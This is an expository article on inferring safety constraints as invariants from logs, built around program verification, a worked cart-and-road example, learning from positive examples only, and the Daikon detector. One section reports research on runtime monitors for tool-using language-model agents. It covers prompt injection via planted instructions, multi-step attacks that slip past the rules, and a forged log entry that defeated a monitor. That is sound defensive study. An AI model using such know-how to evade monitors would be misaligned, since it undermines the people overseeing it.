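# Learning safety constraints as invariants of an agent's environment from observation

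## States, invariants and what it means to rule a state out

An invariant is a statement that is true of every state a system can reach. Computer scientists use invariants to prove programs correct. An invariant rules out every state in which it is false, because the program can never reach such a state, however long it runs. The same reasoning applies to an agent, which is anything that acts step by step on its surroundings, such as a robot or a person operating a machine. If an invariant rules out every harmful state, the agent cannot bring one about.

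Traditionally, an engineer writes the invariant. Research on learning safety constraints examines whether a program can instead infer it from records of what happened in an environment and what agents did there.

One reason to learn safety constraints from observation is that people leave out what seems obvious to them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a household robot in a kitchen. People who ask a friend to make toast don't add that the friend shouldn't break the plates, because a human helper already understands this, and they will easily forget to tell the robot. Programmers leave things out too. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (1999), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, start from the observation that the invariants of working programs are usually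 implicit, so someone who later changes the code can break an assumption they never saw.

A safety rule can be hard to specify even when nobody forgets it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an off-road vehicle that must avoid terrain that would flip it over. The rule is easy to state in words, but an open environment has too many combinations of slope, surface and speed for anyone to list all those that would flip the vehicle.

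### Invariants in program verification

The idea goes back to a 1949 talk by Alan Turing on how to check a large program. He proposed that the programmer make a number of definite assertions that can easily be checked one at a time and that together imply the whole program is correct (Apt and Olderog, *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, 2019). *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) turned this into a formal method. Floyd attached a proposition to each connection in a program's flowchart and required of every command that, if the proposition on the way in is true, the proposition on the way out is too. The propositions then hold after any number of commands.

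Two years later Tony Hoare applied the method to programs written as ordinary text. One of his examples divides n by d through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at n and the quotient q at 0, and each pass subtracts d from r and adds 1 to q. At the end of every pass, n = r + d·q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) takes the values (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is always 17. The pair (12, 2) would give 22, so we know without running the program that it never occurs at the end of a pass.

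Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, extended the method to several processes running at once, which have too many possible orders of execution to test exhaustively. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, and another takes them out. The invariant is that the number of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and b. Lamport also drew a distinction that engineers still use between safety properties, which are claims that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which are claims that something must happen. Merz (2019), in *Formal specification and verification*, repeats the usual summary of safety as "nothing bad ever happens".

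A system can often satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) illustrates this with processes that must never use a shared resource at the same time. An algorithm that never lets any of them use the resource meets the requirement, but nobody would want to use it. Similarly, an agent such as a robot can satisfy a constraint against breaking plates by never moving.

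Some safety properties concern the order of events rather than any single state. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa mention the rule that German traffic lights show yellow before every red phase. A snapshot of a red light does not show whether yellow came first. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, notes that any safety property becomes an invariant once the state has the right extra variables, here one that stores the previous colour. A learning method can find only invariants that belong to its candidate language, the set of statements it can propose. If that language has no variable for the previous colour, the method will not find the traffic-light rule, however many observations it receives.

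### A cart on a track

A small example is enough to define the remaining terms. A cart runs along a track toward a road crossing. Its position x is a whole number of cells from the start, and its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step the operator changes v by −1, 0 or +1, within those limits, and the cart then moves v cells. It starts at x = 0 with v = 0. The road begins at x = 10, and x ≥ 10 counts as failure.

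A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, here the pair (x, v). A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, such as "speed up to 2, hold that until x = 7, then brake to a stop". A *trace* is a recorded sequence of observations and actions. A complete trace under this policy contains the states (0,0), (1,1), (3,2), (5,2), (7,2), (8,1), (8,0) and, between them, the speed changes +1, +1, 0, 0, −1, −1.

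An *observation* is the part of the state that the agent or its log records. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) explains that when an observation doesn't include the whole state, the agent has to infer the rest. Suppose the cart's log holds only x. An entry of 8 could then come from a cart at speed 1, which can stop before the road, or from a cart at speed 3, which cannot. In this case, two successive entries are enough to tell which, because their difference is the speed.

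The *reachable set* contains every state that some allowed sequence of actions leads to from the start, even if no operator has ever gone there. For a finite system, a computer can find this set with the kind of search that Baier and Katoen describe, which begins at the initial state and follows every allowed step until it finds no new states. With x from 0 to 9 and four speeds, the cart has 40 conceivable states short of the road, and the search finds 30 of them. In the grid below, a dash marks a state the cart cannot reach, S marks a reachable state from which the operator can still avoid the road, and D marks a reachable state from which it is too late to do so.

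| | x=0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v=3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | S | D | D | D |
| v=2 | – | – | – | S | S | S | S | S | S | D |
| v=1 | – | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |
| v=0 | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S | S |

A cart at speed 3 must already have made at least one step at speed 1 and one at speed 2, so it has covered at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 cells. The same count for the other speeds gives x ≥ v(v+1)/2, which excludes exactly the ten unreachable states marked with dashes.

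### Ruling states out

The University of Washington's *Lecture 4 and 7* defines an *invariant* as any set of states that contains every reachable state, or equivalently, a statement that is true in every reachable state. Ruling a state out means finding an invariant that it fails. For example, the state (2,3) fails the invariant x ≥ v(v+1)/2, since 2 is less than 6, so no sequence of actions can reach it.

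Invariants differ in strength. The statement x ≥ v is also true in every reachable state, but it rules out only six of the ten unreachable ones. For example, the state (2,2) satisfies x ≥ v, but the cart cannot reach it. So a state that fails an invariant is unreachable, but one that satisfies it may be unreachable too.

Checking a statement against each reachable state in turn is slow for large systems and impossible for infinite ones. An *inductive invariant* avoids this enumeration. It is a statement that is true at the start and that every allowed action preserves. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) calls these two conditions initiation and consecution. Both hold for the cart. At the start, x and the bound v(v+1)/2 are both 0. Speeding up from v to v + 1 moves the cart v + 1 cells and raises the bound by the same amount. When the cart brakes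 or keeps a constant speed, x never falls and the bound never rises.

An invariant can be true without being inductive. The cart is never at x = 3 with speed 3, yet the statement "not (3,3)" fails the one-step test because (0,2) satisfies it and one increase in speed leads from there to (3,3). The state (0,2) is unreachable, so the statement is still true. *CIll* (2026), a work on generating invariants with language models, gives the general rule: whenever a true invariant fails the one-step test, the states that break it are unreachable, and excluding each one is a further invariant that one can add.

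### Failure, and the point of no return

The *failure set* consists of the states in which the harm has already happened. For the cart, these are all the states with x ≥ 10. From some states outside the failure set, harm is already unavoidable. At (9,2), the operator can brake to speed 1, but the cart still rolls onto the road. At (7,3), even the hardest braking leads to (9,2) and then to (10,1).

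In control theory, the *backward reachable tube* (BRT) consists of the failure set and all states from which no choice of actions avoids failure. The *safe set* consists of the remaining states, from each of which some choice of actions avoids failure forever. Qadri and colleagues also require those actions to avoid failure under the worst possible disturbance, such as wind or friction. The cart has no disturbances, so its safe set depends only on the braking distance. An operator who brakes as hard as possible from speed v covers a further (v−1) + (v−2) + … + 0 = v(v−1)/2 cells, so the safe set is x + v(v−1)/2 ≤ 9.

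Four reachable states short of the road violate this formula: (9,2), (7,3), (8,3) and (9,3). The ten unreachable states all satisfy it, so the safe set has 36 members, 26 of which the cart can reach. The formula depends on the brakes as well as on the position of the road. If the operator could reduce the speed by 2 in one step, failure would be unavoidable only from (9,3), though the failure set would not change.

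The choice of actions separates this problem from ordinary program verification. A verifier checks whether any run leads to a bad state, and Baier and Katoen mention one method, searching backward from the bad states and collecting every state that can lead to them. For the cart, that search would collect every state, since the operator can drive on to the road from anywhere on the track. The BRT is smaller because it contains only the states from which every choice leads to the road.

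x ≤ 9 is therefore not an invariant of the cart. It becomes one if something restricts the cart's actions, such as a *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would leave the safe set. According to lecture slides from TU Graz (2020), the strongest inductive invariant that guarantees a given property is the reachable set, and the weakest is the set of all states that cannot reach a violation. For the shielded cart, these are the 26 states it can still visit and the 36 states of the safe set. A learner can guarantee x ≤ 9 by finding any inductive invariant between the two.

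### Laws, regularities and constraints

Suppose a cautious operator drives the cart for a year, never faster than 2 and never past x = 9. Every entry in the log then satisfies x ≥ v(v+1)/2, v ≤ 2 and x ≤ 9, and a program that searches for statements true throughout the log will find all three.

The three formulas are true for different reasons. The formula x ≥ v(v+1)/2 is an *environment law*, an invariant that holds whatever the agent does. The limit v ≤ 2 is a *policy regularity*, a statement true in the data only because of how the observed agent behaved. A bolder operator could pass through (6,3) and still stop at x = 9. The limit x ≤ 9 is a *safety constraint*, a limit on states that the agent could break but should not. It too holds in the log only because of how the operator drove. It differs from v ≤ 2 because breaking it does harm, which a log of positions and speeds does not record.

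The difficulty is clearest in four states that never appear in the log. The cart cannot be in (2,3), but it could have been in (6,3) safely. From (9,3) it could not have stopped in time, and at (12,0) it would have been standing in the road.

Ernst and colleagues found the same mixture in software. They ran a textbook program that sums the elements of an array on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements, each element between −100 and 100. Their detector reported that the result equals the sum of the array, which holds for any input. It also reported that the length lies between 7 and 13, which holds only because they had chosen arrays of those lengths. When they drew 100 arrays from a different distribution, the output came very close to the textbook's own invariants, so more varied data can remove some of the accidental regularities. It would not help with the cart's last limit, because collecting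 more varied data there would mean driving onto the road.

Some ways of confusing these categories are worse than others. An agent that mistakes v ≤ 2 for a safety constraint will raise a *false alarm* at (6,3), a safe state that its learned constraint forbids, and will lose some time. An agent that mistakes x ≤ 9 for a law, as if buffers stood in front of the road, has no reason to brake. An agent that correctly treats x ≤ 9 as a constraint but checks nothing else commits a *miss* at (9,2), an unsafe state that the constraint allows.

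Expert behaviour does not remove the ambiguity. A *demonstration* is a trace of an agent assumed to pursue a goal while respecting the constraint, and *inverse constraint learning* infers the constraint that explains why demonstrators passed up more rewarding behaviour. Kim and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind often forbade everything the expert had not done, which for the cautious operator would mean a ban on speed 3. Qadri and colleagues prove that safe demonstrations alone cannot distinguish the failure set from the BRT. An operator who only wants to stay off the road already avoids the four doomed states, and so drives exactly like one told to avoid those states too.

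A learner needs more than the record of states and actions to sort the statements. If it also knows what each action does, it can show that (2,3) is impossible and (6,3) is not, but that knowledge gives it no reason to prefer x = 9 to x = 10. For that it needs evidence of harm, or at least of what the operator stood to gain, because a driver who keeps to speed 2 despite strong reasons to hurry is better evidence of a limit than a driver in no hurry.

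## Deciding what a set of observations can establish

The cautious operator's log records a year of positions and speeds, with no accidents. Before running any inference on such a log, an engineer should check five assumptions, each of which produces a distinct sign when it fails.

- The log records every variable that safety depends on. When one is missing, the same recorded action in the same recorded state has different results. If the log held only the cart's position, braking at x = 6 would lead sometimes to 6, sometimes to 7 and sometimes to 8, depending on whether the cart arrived at speed 1, 2 or 3.
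- The candidate language can express the safe set. A language that contains only limits on x and limits on v cannot. Suppose carts have safely visited (9,1) and (6,3). The tightest limits that fit are x ≤ 9 and v ≤ 3, and these allow the doomed state (9,3). The sign of trouble is a state, already known to be unsafe, that satisfies every statement that fits the safe data.
- The data contain no unsafe states, or labels mark them. A log without a single crash can still fail here if recording stopped too soon, for example with the cart at (9,2), so it is worth checking how each trace ends. A cart that came to rest before the road was never in a doomed state, because every path from a doomed state leads onto the road.
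- The environment stays the same. If the brakes wear out, braking stops having its old effect from some date onward, whereas a missing variable gives mixed results from the first day.
- The data cover what the new agent will do. The cautious operator's log has no entry at speed 3, so it contains no evidence about where that speed is safe. An engineer can find such gaps by comparing the states that the new agent visits in trials with the states in the log.

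### Learning from safe examples only

Learning theorists call the entries in such a log *positive examples* because each one belongs to the set the learner is trying to identify. Negative examples, which lie outside that set, are scarce because collecting them can cause harm. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) mentions crashing a self-driving car and hitting pedestrians.

If a set fits the positive examples, any larger set that contains it fits them too. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) survey programs that learn rules about the order of events from traces. They point out that the shortest rule consistent with positive examples is "true", which every trace satisfies. For the cart, that rule would permit driving onto the road. In *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022)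 avoid this by preferring strong rules. They look for a rule that fits every example, within a given length, such that no stronger rule of that length or less also fits.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the *closure* to describe what positive examples can establish. The closure is the intersection of all the sets in the candidate language that contain the examples. A state in the closure belongs to every set that could be the right one, so it must be safe if the true safe set is in the language. A state outside the closure may be dangerous or may be safe but unvisited, and the examples can't establish which.

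The choice among the sets that fit also matters more when a learner has only positive examples. If it has both positive and negative examples and the language is not too rich, any set that fits works once there are enough examples. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for some languages, no fixed rule for picking a consistent set works with positive examples alone.

The best-known limit on this kind of learning comes from Mark Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold studied languages as sets of strings, but the argument applies equally to safe sets. The learner receives an endless sequence of members of the set, in any order, with every member appearing at least once. It guesses the set after each one, and it succeeds if from some point on it always makes the same correct guess. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a proof that no learner can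 succeed on every set in a collection that includes an endless chain of sets, each containing the last and more, and the union of them all.

On an endless track, the rules "stay at or below cell 1", "stay at or below cell 2" and so on, together with "no limit", form such a collection. A learner that keeps seeing only positions 0 and 1 must eventually settle on limit 1, or it would fail on a track where the limit really is 1. If position 2 then appears, the learner must eventually settle on limit 2 for the same reason. Adding each new position only after the learner has settled on the previous limit produces a proper record of a track with no limit, yet the learner changes its guess forever and never settles on "no limit". A learner that guesses "no limit" early avoids this problem but fails on a track that has a limit, because safe positions will never contradict its guess.

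Johnson stresses that the theorem covers every learner, whatever its memory or built-in preferences, and that the difficulty comes from how the sets relate to one another rather than how complicated each one is. If "no limit" were not in the collection, a learner could succeed by always guessing the lowest limit that fits. Negative examples can also make a collection learnable. According to Gold's abstract, in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the large class of context-sensitive languages is learnable from an informant who tells the learner whether each string belongs. With positive examples alone, even the much simpler regular languages are not learnable.

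Gold required the learner to identify the exact answer in a possibly infinite collection. A learner of safety constraints can instead consider only a finite list of candidates and accept a constraint that is slightly too strict.

### The elimination method

The elimination method starts with all the candidates and drops each one that an observation falsifies. The learned constraint is the conjunction of the remaining candidates, so a state must satisfy all of them. Ernst and colleagues' detector, which fills in templates such as "x ≤ c", works this way. Ernst and colleagues found that its running time depends mainly on how many candidates remain, because it stops checking a candidate as soon as one observation falsifies it.

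Suppose the candidate constraints for the cart are upper limits on x, v and x + 2v. These can express the safe set exactly, because the safe states are those with x ≤ 9 and x + 2v ≤ 12. A single trip through (0,0), (1,1), (3,2), (5,2), (7,2), (8,1) and (8,0) rules out every limit tighter than x ≤ 8, v ≤ 2 and x + 2v ≤ 11, so the learned constraint is the conjunction of these three. It allows 22 of the 26 safe states that the cart can reach. The other four, (9,0), (9,1), (8,2) and (6,3), are false alarms. A second trip that passes through (8,2) and (9,1) and stops at (9,0) would clear the first three. Clearing (6,3) requires a trip at speed 3, which the cautious operator never makes.

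The first guarantee is that the learned constraint has no misses. It assumes that the safe set is a conjunction of candidates and that every observation was safe. Every safe state satisfies x ≤ 9 and x + 2v ≤ 12, so no safe observation can eliminate either candidate. The learned constraint therefore contains both, and any state it allows is safe. This holds for any number of observations, however they were chosen.

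One bad entry can break the guarantee. If (9,2) is wrongly logged as safe, it eliminates x + 2v ≤ 12, because x + 2v is 13 at that state. The learned constraint will then allow (9,2) no matter how much more data arrives. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* notes that noisy measurements and uncertain categories produce wrong labels of this kind. Neider and Roy describe methods that tolerate wrong labels by looking for the rule that misclassifies the smallest share of safe and unsafe examples. That rule may classify an unsafe example as safe, so these methods can't guarantee that every unsafe state is ruled out.

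The second guarantee limits false alarms. With n candidates there are 2ⁿ possible constraints, because each candidate is either in the conjunction or not. (Schapire and Chen (2018), in *COS 511*, call these monotone conjunctions.) Call a constraint bad if it would forbid more than a share ε of the observations from the source that produced the log. A bad constraint fits one observation with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits m independent observations with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one bad constraint fits all the data is therefore at most 2ⁿ · e^(−εm). Washington University in St. Louis course notes use the same step of adding up the probabilities. To keep the total below δ, the learner needs

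m ≥ (1/ε)(n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)).

For 50 candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is 100 × (34.66 + 3.00), or about 3,770 observations. The University of Washington's *Example of a PAC learner* keeps (1 − ε)ᵐ instead of the exponential, which lowers the number slightly to 3,747. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 390 more observations, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten.

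Counting constraints fails when the limits can be any real number, because there are infinitely many candidates. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) gives a bound of the same form for this case, (1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) up to a constant factor, provided that the intersection of any sets in the language is also in the language. Here d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that the language can divide into allowed and forbidden in every possible way. For rectangles in a plane, d is 4. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that outputting the closure of the safe examples achieves the best possible bound of this kind, up to a constant factor.

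### What counts as one observation

The false-alarm bound assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed source. The definition of learning in the Washington University in St. Louis notes includes the same assumption. The steps of one trace are not independent, since after (5,2) the cart can only be at (6,1), (7,2) or (8,3). A cart parked overnight at (8,0) may add thousands of entries to the log without adding any information.

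Counting the same observation more than once can make a coincidence look like an invariant. This happened to Ernst and colleagues with a program that sums arrays. Their detector reports that a variable is never zero if the probability of seeing no zeros by chance is below 1%. It calculates this probability as (1 − 1/r)ᵛ, where v is the number of observations and r is the number of values in the variable's range, assuming all are equally likely. The first elements of their 100 random arrays ranged from −99 to 96, so r = 196. For 100 observations the probability is about 60%, so the absence of a zero could easily be a coincidence. But the detector recorded each array's first element again on every pass through the loop, 1,107 times in all. With v = 1,107 the formula gives 0.35%, so the detector reported that the first element is never zero, although nothing in the program prevents it from being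 zero. Ernst and colleagues recognised the fault and planned to stop counting repeated values.

The usual remedy is to count *episodes*, which are runs from start to finish. If every trip starts afresh under the same conditions, the learner can treat a whole trip as one observation. A trip falsifies a candidate constraint if any state in it does. ε is then the share of future trips on which the constraint would raise at least one false alarm. Collecting 3,770 trips at ten a day takes just over a year.

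The bound does not apply to a new policy, because the policy is part of the source. The cautious operator could drive another 3,770 trips without setting off the limit v ≤ 2. A bolder operator who passes through (6,3) on every trip would set it off every time, so the false-alarm rate would go from 0% to 100%. The guarantee of no misses still holds for a new operator if the track and brakes stay the same, because its proof doesn't depend on how often any state occurs.

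Often an engineer only wants to know how often a single statement could fail, given that it has not failed so far. If it fails with probability p in each episode, the probability of no failure in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For a statement that held in 1,000 independent episodes, the bound is about 0.3%.

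Even so, an agent with a failure rate of 0.3% would break the statement about 30 times in 10,000 episodes. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a failure. The rule also applies only to a statement chosen before anyone looked at the data. If the learner started with 50 candidates and kept those that were never violated, the 3 becomes ln(50/0.05), or 6.9, and 1,000 clean episodes give a bound of about 0.7%.

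### Hidden state and incomplete logs

More episodes do not make up for an unrecorded variable. A system has *hidden state* when two different states produce the same observation, as happens when the cart's log leaves out its speed. A learner that receives only x will find many safe trips that ended at x = 9 and infer the constraint x ≤ 9, which also allows the doomed state (9,2). The constraint has misses even though every trip was safe, because no statement about x alone describes the safe set.

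A designer who knows how the cart moves could be stricter and allow an observation only if every reachable state that produces it is safe. Since (7,3) is doomed, the limit would have to be x ≤ 6. That limit would cause false alarms in 8 of the 26 reachable safe states, so it is better to record the speed.

Some systems can't record the missing variable while they run. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis by camera, with a neural network estimating its position on the taxiway. The network outputs a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the aircraft may take an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set. Calibrating the size of these sets requires camera images paired with true positions, so somebody has to record the missing variable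 at least once. The chosen probability also holds only for images from the same distribution as the calibration images, and a policy that steers the aircraft to unusual places changes the distribution of images the camera captures.

Records of software agents often lack an event rather than a physical quantity. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) used a monitor to check published traces of language-model agents against rules written in temporal logic. The agents call tools to read email, move money or delete files. Each of the five general rules requires approval before a risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. The rules were written by hand, but a program that learned such rules would depend on the same traces.

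The rules caught 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads. They also fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs in the log contained an approval, so "no payment without approval" amounted to "no payment". Kekatos and colleagues note that a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. They conclude that the usefulness of formal monitoring depends as much on what the log contains as on the range of rules the logic can state. Elimination would do no better on these runs, because it would discard the approval rule at the first harmless payment, which appears in the log without an approval.

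The candidate language also had gaps. STAC contains 483 attacks that each build up through harmless-looking steps, and 136 of them ended in actions that none of the five rules covered, such as changes to spam filters or calendars.

Traces with more context made better rules possible. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the payee appears among the past transactions, but in the attack, the account number appears only in an email. The last action is the same in both, so a rule that checks one action at a time can't distinguish them. A rule that fires only on payees absent from earlier account records cut the alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, though the reduction in alarms also held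 across 700 runs from many models.

Better record-keeping would not supply the approvals missing from AgentDojo, because the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which the agent must ask the user before changing anything, and found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench traces. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so we can't use it to test whether a rule about approvals would catch them.

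A log can also contain false entries. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that listed the attacker's account as a known payee, 94% of the banking runs the payee rule had flagged passed as safe. They changed the rule to trust an account number only if it came from a lookup the agent had made itself, and the planted line no longer worked on any run. The two versions of the rule had identical detection and false-alarm rates on the original traces, so those rates gave no reason to prefer the secure version.

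## Inferring invariants from records of ordinary behaviour

Logs of ordinary behaviour are easy to collect because they accumulate whenever a program or machine runs. Daikon, a detector that Ernst and colleagues described in 1999 and named later, infers invariants from such logs, and other researchers have adapted it to robots. Daikon uses the elimination method, then drops candidates that might have survived by chance. This second step makes the output easier to read, but it can remove a limit that safety depends on.

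### How Daikon works

Daikon analyses the values of variables at chosen *program points*, such as the start and end of each procedure. A helper program adds code that makes the software write the values of all variables in use at each point to a trace file. Daikon analyses each point separately because a statement can hold when a procedure starts and fail when it ends. For the cart, one program point is enough, with one entry (x, v) per step.

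Daikon then adds derived variables, such as the length, sum or last element of an array, so that it can find invariants about quantities that are not named in the program. In a 563-line text-replacement program, this raised the average number of variables per program point from 6 to 71, and the running time grew roughly with the square of the number of variables. Ernst and colleagues therefore limited the derived variables to a few kinds and did not, for example, multiply every variable by every possible constant.

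The next step is to fill in templates with these variables. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, describe a version with 75 kinds of invariant, including the following:

- Ranges, such as a ≤ x ≤ b.
- Orderings, such as x ≤ y.
- Linear relations, such as z = ax + by + c. Three observations are enough to fix the constants, and every later observation tests them.
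- Implications, such as "if a node in a tree has a left child, the child's value is no larger than the node's".

Daikon checks the candidates against the trace and discards each one at its first counterexample. In *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues counted how many candidates each step removed for a set of small textbook programs. The traces falsified 272,454 of the 275,162 candidates, or 99%. The chance test removed 1,983 of the remaining 2,708, and a redundancy check removed another 207. Daikon reported the other 518.

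Daikon's redundancy check does not change which states the output rules out. For example, if Daikon reports that x lies between 7 and 13, it can leave out "x is not 0". The chance test removed almost three quarters of the candidates that had held in every observation, and the output rules out fewer states as a result.

### The chance test

Suppose a variable x can be any integer from 0 to 9, and the log never shows it as 0. If all ten values were equally likely, the probability of seeing no 0 in n independent observations would be 0.9ⁿ, which is 1.08% for 43 observations and 0.97% for 44. With a threshold of 1%, Daikon therefore reports "x is never 0" only from the 44th observation.

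In 1999, Ernst and colleagues used a 1% threshold partly to show what spurious results look like, and they recommended a much smaller one for real use. A tool that tests a million coincidental properties at 1% will report about 10,000 of them. Daikon's manual nevertheless gives a default confidence limit of 0.99, which is the same threshold.

Each kind of invariant has its own confidence formula. For the ordering a < b, the manual gives a confidence of 1 − 1/2ⁿ after n observations, as if each observation were a coin toss. Seven observations are then enough, since 1 − 1/128 is 0.992. This is weak evidence for a safety claim, because a statement that fails 30% of the time still holds in all seven independent observations with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%.

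A coincidence that passes the test makes the learned constraint too strict, which causes false alarms, but the test can also suppress a true limit, leaving the constraint too loose and able to cause misses. The test suppressed a true limit in the program that sums arrays, whose elements Ernst and colleagues had drawn from the range −100 to 100. From 100 samples at the start of the program, the detector reported that no element was below −100 but did not report the upper limit of 100. Ernst and colleagues note that another run might have produced only the upper limit, both limits or neither.

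The rule behind this result reports a limit if values near it occur about as often as expected, or if the most extreme value occurs much more often than expected, as if something had cut off the values beyond it. Suppose an operator usually stops the cart at x = 7 and has rolled forward to x = 9 only once. The rule would not report x ≤ 9, because high positions are rare in the log. Without any other limit on position, the learned constraint would allow a cart to stand in the road at (12,0). The rule works better if the operator stops at x = 9 on every trip, because the log then contains many entries at the limit.

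The elimination method guarantees no misses only if the learner keeps every candidate that the data have not falsified, so an engineer who wants that guarantee should turn off the chance test. Doing so makes the list longer and stricter. For the textbook programs, it would have added as many as 1,983 statements to the 518 that Daikon reported, and any of them could cause false alarms.

### How well Daikon recovers known invariants

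The textbook programs came from David Gries's *The Science of Programming*, which derives programs from formal specifications, so Ernst and colleagues could check Daikon's output against known correct answers. Daikon found every precondition, postcondition and loop invariant that Gries had stated in the two chapters they tested. It also found that the variable N equals the length of the array, which the summing program needs but Gries had left out. But Ernst and colleagues had added templates to their list while analysing these programs, so this was a favourable test.

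In a later test on other programs, Ernst, Perkins and colleagues gave Daikon's output to ESC/Java, a tool that tries to prove statements from a program's code. ESC/Java proved over 95% of the statements, and Daikon had found over 90% of those needed for the verification. *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) reports less favourable results on 25 classes, some from standard libraries and some written by students. Daikon produced about five times as many relevant statements as the programmers had written, but it found only about 60% of the programmers' own statements, and about a third of its output was incorrect or irrelevant.

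These figures are compatible because they are measured against different standards, and a proof may not need everything that a programmer thought worth writing down. But anyone who plans to use the output as a safety constraint should worry about the missing 40%, since a limit that a programmer bothered to write down may well matter. *Inferring Better Contracts* (2011) reports that a tool building on the programmers' simple statements could infer 75% of the complete specifications for a library of data structures.

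More data from the same source eventually stops changing the output. When Ernst and colleagues compared the results for 2,000 and 2,500 tests of the text-replacement program, only 2.5% of the two-variable invariants from either set lacked an identical counterpart in the other. But a stable result can still be a policy regularity. In a program that implements a stack, Daikon reported that the stack never contains a null element. This was true only because the test suite never put one there, and rerunning that suite would never have revealed the reason. The limit v ≤ 2 inferred from the cautious operator's log would be just as stable.

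A log of apparently ordinary runs can also contain failures that nobody noticed. Ernst and colleagues expected one index in the text-replacement program to always be larger than another when a certain procedure started, but Daikon reported only that it was at least as large. They searched the trace for calls where the two were equal and found several in which the first index was 101 or more, although its array had only 100 elements. The program had run past the end of the array without reporting an error. They then removed the tests that caused these calls and reran the inference. They noticed the problem only because they had expected a different invariant from the one Daikon reported.

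### Interval templates on the cart

Suppose that over the year the cautious operator visits all 25 safe states that the cart can reach at speed 2 or less. A learner that uses only interval templates infers 0 ≤ x ≤ 9 and 0 ≤ v ≤ 2. These limits allow 30 combinations of position and speed: the 25 safe states, four states that the cart cannot reach, and the doomed state (9,2). They cause one false alarm, because they exclude the safe state (6,3), and one miss, because they allow (9,2).

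This miss can easily occur, because a cart at (7,2) that holds its speed moves to (9,2) without breaking either limit. More safe data would not fix it, because intervals cannot represent braking distance.

The intervals forbid the other three doomed states, (7,3), (8,3) and (9,3), only because they forbid speed 3 altogether. If a bolder operator passes through (6,3) once and still stops in time, the speed limit rises to 3. This safe observation removes the false alarm, but it makes the learned constraint more dangerous because all four doomed states now satisfy the limits.

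Ernst and colleagues' original list also included templates for the sum and difference of two variables. The largest value of x + v in any safe state is 10, so the sum template adds x + v ≤ 10. The table compares the possible constraints.

| Learned constraint | (6,3), safe | (9,2), doomed | (7,3), doomed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 2 | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 2, x + v ≤ 10 | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
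| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 3, x + v ≤ 10 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| x ≤ 9, v ≤ 3, x + 2v ≤ 12 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

For the cautious operator's log, the sum template removes the only miss. Once the log includes (6,3), the template still excludes three of the four doomed states but allows (7,3). Only a limit on x + 2v classifies every reachable state correctly, and Daikon doesn't derive x + 2v by default. An engineer can add it as an extra variable, but the idea then comes from the engineer's knowledge of brakes.

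The learner can also solve this by inferring implications, with a separate limit on x for each speed. It then gets x ≤ 9 at speeds 0 and 1, x ≤ 8 at speed 2 and x ≤ 6 at speed 3. These limits also classify every reachable state correctly, but each rests on fewer observations. Even a bold operator can visit only one safe state at speed 3, so the chance test might suppress the limit for that speed, where braking takes the longest.

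### Limits that depend on a robot's situation

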